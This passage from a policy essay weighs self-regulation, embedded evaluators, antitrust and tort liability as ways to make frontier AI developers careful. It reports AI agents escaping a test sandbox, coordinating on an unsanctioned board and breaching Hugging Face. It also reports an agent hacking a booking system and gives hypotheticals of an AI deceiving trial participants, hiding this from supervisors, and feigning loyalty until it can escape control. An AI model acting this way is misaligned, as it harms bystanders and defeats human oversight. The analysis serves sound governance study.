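Embarrassing operators in front of their peers did not always work. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its two top executives soon left. INPO had found the problem first, but the company's leaders faced consequences only after the regulator closed the plant. INPO also had the backing of the operators' mutual insurance company, which required membership.

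In December 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to sign up to codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its first decade, however, companies assessed their own progress and did not need an outside inspector to confirm their reports, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

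King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so the researchers had data on both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory its size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

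Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison may partly reflect which companies joined rather than what membership did. A dirty company gains more from the reputation that membership brings than a clean one does, and may also find it harder to improve. The result also covers routine emissions, not accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership cut accidents by more than half. That fits the idea that companies share a reputation, since an explosion is more likely to make the news than a steady leak into a river.

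In their study of shared reputations, Barnett and King found that a chemical accident did less damage to other companies' share prices after Responsible Care began. So the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though members' emissions did not improve faster. An AI club could also protect developers' reputations without making them safer, and by calming the public it might weaken the fear that made its members careful.

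Both industries had a shocking accident and a shared reputation to protect. INPO also had inspectors from outside the plant, grades that rival executives could compare, an insurer that insisted on membership and a regulator that could close a reactor. We can't tell from two cases that differ in so many ways which difference mattered most. But I doubt the inspections alone would have achieved as much, given what happened at Peach Bottom.

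AI developers also compete for the same customers and engineers, which makes it harder for them to police one another. When the nuclear operators founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so one company could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed something closer to INPO than to Responsible Care. He wanted developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities, without stopping training, so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every frontier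 developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments coordinate with one another, including authoritarian ones.

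Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei (2026) hopes good practice will spread this way, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies soon become much more interested in it.

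Pressure from recruits has the advantage of not requiring rivals to agree. But recruits can reward only what they can see, and a company can attract them with promises it has not yet carried out.

Anthropic put its promise into practice on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text.

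Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval first. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers and had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. He argues that six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave much unread. Krell works for a security firm and may stand to gain from more auditing, but the problem he describes had already come up.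 According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and decides which employees they can talk to. Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces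 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised.

Anthropic's example therefore influenced its rival, but only partly. In October METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. It could tell the public which companies refuse, but no regulator backs it up by penalizing them. INPO could keep its reports secret because a regulator and an insurer could act on serious faults, and that secrecy encouraged plant managers to be frank. An AI evaluator has almost no means of pressure except publication, so a dispute over redactions matters more than it would in a nuclear plant.

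### The White House Accord

The other arrangement that autumn covers more companies but commits them to less. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so not every signatory company is a frontier developer. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign.

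Each signatory promises four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

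The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop or release a model.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the signatories did not name a common auditor or testing method, so audits of very different depth can satisfy the accord. Each auditor reports to the company's own directors, and the accord does not commit companies to share the reports with one another, so a developer may learn little about whether its rivals are holding back.

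On paper, the accord goes further than early Responsible Care because it brings in an outside assessor from the start. But like early Responsible Care, it has no sanction. A signatory that skipped the precaution in the running example would still save money, and nothing in the accord would make it give up the savings.

A shared agreement can even lower expectations. OpenAI presented its November programme as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this claim plausible and welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to act. But he concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. CityNews reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that the accord was still voluntary in early December, while members of Congress were circulating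 several bills, some of which would require continuous independent evaluation.

### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

Even if developers wanted stronger rules for themselves, American law might stop them. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against the ways it helps competition.

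Sharing information about threats usually passes this test. A developer that warns its rivals about a new way to get round a model's safeguards leaves each of them free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed them properly. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests using this statement as a template for sharing information about AI incidents, weaknesses and defences.

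An agreement to slow down is different because it limits competition. If five companies agree to release their next models six months late, customers wait longer for a better product, and no company in the group can win them over by releasing sooner. A cartel has the same effect when its members agree to produce less, and under competition law the effect matters much more than the motive. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports the view of the law firm Vinson & Elkins that joint safety testing is lawful, but that the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation.

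The Supreme Court has rejected safety as a defence before. In 1978 it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that companies may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One antitrust expert polled in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

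The line between the two kinds of cooperation is not always clear. Suppose developers agree that every new model must undergo three months of testing. This is a technical standard of the kind industries often set, but it is also an agreement among rivals to delay their products. Judging by the models of racing in the previous section, the delay would be the most useful part, because a company that tests alone risks being overtaken. Antitrust law is therefore strictest towards cooperation that would remove the pressure to race, and most lenient towards the kinds developers have least reason to avoid, such as sharing warnings.

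Competition law makes it harder for developers to punish one another. Each developer can decide alone to slow down or to publish its test results, but if four of them jointly refuse to deal with a careless fifth, they may face a claim that they colluded against a competitor.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei saw the problem when he published his first essay. He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman wanted federal safety requirements too, but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

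The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Talks about safety are probably lawful already, as Lehane said. Amodei's second step also includes limits on the pace of progress, which are much harder to defend without government help.

Officials were wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that in his personal opinion "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep smaller ones out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Two former officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once had Woodward's job, argued that antitrust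 law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, according to Mondaq.

Kanter's second point is true of faults a company can fix in its own product. It is less convincing for precautions that cost a developer more than they save, or that let a rival overtake it.

Smaller competitors shared Ferguson's suspicion. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would write under a waiver. He has a commercial interest in keeping the large companies from setting the terms. Still, a joint standard that costs $100 million a year burdens a small company much more than it burdens OpenAI, even if nobody designs it to exclude rivals.

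Earlier in 2026, before the quarrel became public, some senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce poll did not want an exemption. They most often said that agencies should issue guidance, or answer quickly when companies ask whether a particular plan is lawful. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in September, and the experts were still asking for it in mid-November.

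Agency guidance would be of limited help. Companies would learn from it when the agency does not intend to act against them, and a judge may find it persuasive, but private parties could still sue.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and Google in a federal court in San Francisco on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the essay proposed a slowdown and that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted the proposal in their public replies. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

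According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety's sake but complain that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability." Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies govern its safety. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of Johnson's view that restraint becomes a duty only once a collective scheme exists.

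To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the public statements are weak evidence of one. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit him to any date or amount of delay. Outlook India reported that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This vagueness may protect the companies in court, but it also makes the statements nearly useless as a safety commitment. A worried rival would need a precise and verifiable promise to slow down, which would be much better evidence for the plaintiffs.

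The court had not decided the case by 19 November, when Legal 500 described the four companies' odd position. Subscribers were suing them for allegedly agreeing on voluntary standards, while the president had invited them to regulate themselves together but offered them no immunity.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. If a law imposes the delay, rivals do not have to agree on one, and a company that obeys the law can expect the others to face the same penalty for breaking it. By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

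## Can the threat of lawsuits make developers careful enough?

Congress would have to pass the law Amodei wants, but tort law already lets people sue for compensation when someone's careless or dangerous conduct harms them. American judges have built most of this law case by case, and it differs somewhat from state to state. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that AI developers, like everyone else, owe a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract, so someone who never bought anything from the developer can sue.

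Liability for damages makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the running example, the precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, the precaution would save it $500 million a year in expected damages and cost only $100 million. (Like the other figures in this section, these leave out the developer's own loss from an accident.) The developer would then have a financial reason to take the precaution, even without moral concern or an agreement with its rivals. Nobody would have to sue, as long as the developer's managers expected to pay if something went wrong.

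### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Negligence covers most other accidents.

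In theory, both strict liability and negligence lead the developer to buy the precaution. Under strict liability, buying it cuts expected damages from $1 billion a year to $500 million. Under negligence, buying it cuts them to zero if the court regards the precaution as reasonable care.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much dangerous activity they lead to. Even with the precaution, the developer has a 1% yearly chance of an accident, which means $500 million of expected harm a year. Suppose its models earn $300 million a year before it pays for safety or damages, and bring no further benefit to anyone else. Under negligence, it buys the precaution, keeps $200 million and stays in business, although society is $300 million worse off. Under strict liability, it would lose $300 million a year, so it would have to stop, or wait until it could make its models safer.

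Courts in negligence cases could ask whether a developer should have built such a system at all, but they seldom ask that kind of question. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects that courts will likewise ask only whether an AI developer used established safety methods. If those methods are inadequate, a developer could follow all of them, cause a disaster and owe no damages.

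For now, negligence is the more likely rule. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability, and the legal research institute LawAI suggests limiting it to a few grave harms, such as those from biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

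A plaintiff in a negligence case must show what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult in a field with few settled standards. Developers' own promises may help plaintiffs do this. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, so ignoring a commitment such as the White House Accord could count against a company in court, even though the accord has no sanction of its own. That legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less.

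### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether society should control a danger through liability or through regulation. Frontier AI gets a mixed score:

| Determinant | Liability is the better choice when... | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | companies know more about it than officials do | Favours liability, though nobody understands the most extreme risks well |
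| Ability to pay | the company could pay for the harm | Favours regulation for catastrophes |
| Chance of escaping suit | victims know who harmed them and can prove it | Favours regulation, except where the victim and the cause are plain |
| Administrative cost | occasional lawsuits cost less than constant supervision | Slightly favours liability |

Lawsuits are only slightly cheaper to administer than regulation. They cost little until somebody is hurt, whereas an agency has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. But there are only a few frontier developers to supervise, and a single dispute about why a model misbehaved could occupy experts for years.

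In the running example, if victims sue successfully after only half of all accidents, the precaution is worth $250 million to the developer, which still buys it. A court could make up for the accidents without a successful suit by doubling the damages in the suits that succeed.

Limited assets are a worse problem. A developer with $8 billion can lose no more than $8 billion, whatever harm it does. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it only 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the developer could not pay them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In this example, a developer needs at least $10 billion in assets before liability makes it careful, or $20 billion if half its victims never sue.

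The largest developers could pay much more than $8 billion, but a catastrophe could also cause far more than $50 billion in harm. A company that can pay $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs the world $100 billion or $10 trillion.

Negligence has an unexpected advantage over strict liability. If the developer with $8 billion skips the precaution, it faces a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $160 million. Taking the precaution only halves that loss under strict liability but removes it under negligence, which makes the precaution worth buying. Negligence has this advantage only if the court holds a careless developer responsible for all its accidents, including those the precaution would not have prevented.

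Shavell concluded that the law is broadly right to leave typical accidents to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. An AI catastrophe resembles those hazards in the ways he considers most important, because the company could not pay for the harm and might well never be sued.

### Victims who cannot sue

Suppose the $50 billion of harm falls evenly on 50 million people. Each loses $1,000, and hardly anyone hires a lawyer over that amount. Deterrence by lawsuit is itself a public good, so each victim also has a reason to let the others sue. Class actions solve part of this problem, because one firm can represent all the victims and take its fee from the award. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". Such firms can do less when the victims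 live in dozens of countries with different laws.

Victims must also prove what caused the harm. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Even after an obvious accident, it can be hard to prove that carelessness was to blame. In the running example, the precaution halves the risk, so half of a careless developer's accidents would have happened even with the precaution. A plaintiff normally has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. An even chance is not enough, so plaintiffs with no evidence beyond these statistics would lose every case.

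Plaintiffs will usually have better evidence than that. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without looking inside the software. Under strict liability, plaintiffs also would not have to argue about the precaution the developer failed to take, but they would still have to show that this developer's model caused the damage.

Some contributions to risk are too indirect for either rule. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay for the harm, but nobody could plausibly sue Meta, even though publishing its model made the harm more likely.

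Liability is weakest against the largest risks. Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts. Before a catastrophe, people who have been put in danger but not harmed usually have no claim, because tort law compensates injuries. About a dozen lawsuits allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms. Such cases give developers a good reason to protect their users, but they may also draw money and staff away from work on risks that nobody can sue over yet.

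### Should tort law lead or assist?

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a supplement to regulation. It can hold developers liable before governments regulate frontier AI, and strengthen the regulations afterwards, because a company that breaks a safety rule would risk damages as well as a fine. Courts can also judge each case once the facts are known, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Apart from the problems of proof and payment, judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability because they think it unfair. Cases can take years or even decades, and most settle before a judge has clarified the law.

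Weil wants liability to play the central role, with other policies filling the gaps. He argues that no regulator can write rules that would make very capable systems safe, because nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. A company that obeys a rulebook has little reason to look for better precautions, whereas under strict liability it benefits from any discovery that prevents harm. He accepts that courts may develop the law too slowly, so he wants legislatures to enact the liability rules before accidents happen.

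In his 2025 article, Weil adds that liability can work even when people disagree about the risk. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is, but a court can wait and measure the actual harm. This argument is strong when the company can pay for the damage. If an accident would bankrupt the company or leave no working court, the law has to apply before the accident happens, which requires a forecast of the risk.

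Both sides agree that existing tort law deters catastrophes poorly, but they disagree mainly over whether reform could make it work better. Weil proposes two reforms. The first would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, so that an insurer would examine the risk before release. The second is a new use for punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the victim's loss.

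### Charging for disasters that have not happened

Weil would make a developer pay punitive damages after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, and the jury awards them $10 million in compensation, or $100,000 each for their losses. The jury also decides that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and adds the expected loss of $2 billion as punitive damages.

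A punitive award equal to the expected loss from a catastrophe is large enough only if using the system is certain to lead to a lawsuit. Otherwise, the award has to be larger. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss that nobody could pay for, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of causing a related accident that does $200 million of harm. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, the award after that accident must be $20 billion, or 100 times the compensation.

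American courts rarely allow such ratios. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times $200 million is $1.8 billion, and a 5% chance of paying that gives the developer an expected cost of $90 million, 9% of what Weil's method requires.

The court has made exceptions. In 1993 it upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. That reasoning is close to Weil's. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and may count only potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

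Weil acknowledges that courts resist high multiples and that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. State courts and legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limit.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur. If one expert put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in this example would be $200 billion by the first estimate and $2 billion by the second. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. He is right, but some policies depend on the estimate less than others. A rule requiring a $100 million test could be worthwhile under either expert's estimate.

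His proposal also depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. In the example there are 500 small accidents for every catastrophe, so each award has to cover one five-hundredth of the $10 trillion. Weil himself contrasts a world with 1,000 such "warning shots" per catastrophe with one that has only ten:

| Small accidents per catastrophe | Punitive award needed after each | Multiple of the $200 million compensation |
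|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 50 |
| 500 | $20 billion | 100 |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 5,000 |

With only ten, no company could pay the award, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

Whether small accidents come first probably depends on the risk. In 2026 there were several warnings from AI agents that broke into computers without doing great damage. There may be fewer warnings for biological weapons, because the first successful use could be the catastrophe and a failed attempt might stay secret. The hardest case is a model that hides its aims. Weil notes that it might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to break free of human control. The makers of clumsy systems would then have to pay awards, but the maker of the most dangerous system would not, because it had not yet caused any harm.

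A lawsuit also requires someone to learn of the accident, and the prospect of a $20 billion award gives a developer a strong reason to keep quiet. Some incidents that warn of greater danger do almost no harm themselves. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The compensation for a missed fitness class is so small that even 5,000 times that amount would not trouble a large company.

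### The breach of Hugging Face

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which researchers test whether a model can create a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. A similar but much smaller incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), citing METR's investigation, reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

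Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, since it had to investigate the attack and repair its systems. Its customers might have claims too, but the agents took little from them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) lists five datasets, apparently connected with hacking challenges, and some records of searches. OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it built and ran the agents. Other cases may be less simple, since victims may also be able to sue a company that deployed someone else's agent, or even the company that was hacked, according to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

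The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. But it requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person telling it to. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act over shopping agents made by Perplexity, an AI company, but those agents were acting for human users. British law may have a similar gap, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

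Schneier asks how the breach differs from the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of control. A court upheld the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, even though he had not meant to do damage. But Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers without permission, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack test targets.

A negligence claim looks more promising. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and ran hacking-capable models in an environment that failed to contain them. Hugging Face would also have little trouble proving who carried out the attack, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents did.

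The difficulty would be recovering damages, because courts in many states don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when nobody has suffered physical injury or property damage. Even if Hugging Face overcame that obstacle, it could claim only modest losses. Suppose they came to $10 million, an invented figure. If Hugging Face also proved recklessness and won punitive damages of nine times that amount, OpenAI would pay $100 million in all.

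Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm suggests that the danger may have been much greater. If the breach revealed even a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, the expected loss was $1 billion, ten times the largest likely award of $100 million. OpenAI's two-week pause in training may also have cost more than $100 million, so fear of damages alone hardly explains the pause.

A suit also depended on somebody noticing the attack. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A less watchful victim might never have discovered the attack or known whom to sue.

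Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to address the problem of intent. The developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The court could also infer the system's state of mind from its behaviour, as it does with people. A rule like this would make the case much easier to win but would not increase the award.

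### Bills in Congress and the dispute over a waiver

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, which most courts have not done with software. People could sue a developer for careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue under strict liability if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. The bill would let courts infer a defect from the circumstances, which would help victims when nobody can explain a model's behaviour. Developers could not use their terms of service to take away the right to sue. If the developer were insolvent, the victim could claim against the company that deployed the system, so careless developers would get less protection from having limited assets.

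The bill is better suited to a chatbot that harms a customer than to an accident during testing. Its strict liability covers defects that existed "at the time of sale or distribution", but the harm at Hugging Face came from models OpenAI was still testing.

By 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they wrote with hacking in mind (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would make developers liable if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that companies running agents would also be liable if they ran an agent knowingly and it recklessly caused damage.

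OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about the ability it was testing for, so the bill would fill the gap that the breach exposed. Liability would still depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard, which makes the bill closer to negligence than to strict liability. At a hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives could face prison, which would remain a threat even if the company had no money left to pay damages.

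On 7 October, a House Democrat also published a draft proposal to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Most American tort law is state law, so if the override extended to ordinary tort claims, victims could lose more than the new duty gave them.

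The Trump administration has generally resisted new rules for AI, but it defended liability. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI laboratories "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* compared this with what Amodei had written a few days before. The waiver Amodei had asked for covered only antitrust law, so a person harmed by an AI system would have kept the same right to sue.

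Bessent repeated the charge on television, saying the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). Each company can slow down on its own, but that does not help one that fears being overtaken. Hawley also opposed the request, though he correctly called it an antitrust exemption.

Bessent's criticism better fits OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm involving AI, which FedScoop also reports. A limit on liability has the same effect as limited assets. In the running example, any cap below $10 billion would make the precaution unprofitable, even for a developer that could afford to pay far more. In February, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a different Illinois bill that would increase developers' exposure. Much like the AI LEAD Act, the Illinois General Assembly's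 *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would let people bring product liability claims against developers.

### Liability in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The member states and the European Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

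The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The new version expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Member states may no longer cap a producer's total liability.

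A claimant still has to identify a defect, and a producer can normally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. That defence weakens the incentive Weil values most, which is to look for dangers nobody has yet found. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law.

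## What can be done about harm that no developer could pay for?

The new European directive forbids member states from capping a producer's liability, but a producer still can't pay more than its assets. The $100 million precaution is therefore worth only $80 million a year to the developer with $8 billion under strict liability. An insurer could cover more of the harm and charge the developer for the risk. The law could also make rival developers pay, or an industry pool like the one that covers American nuclear plants. A fourth proposal would require a deposit from the developer before any harm occurs.

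### Compulsory insurance

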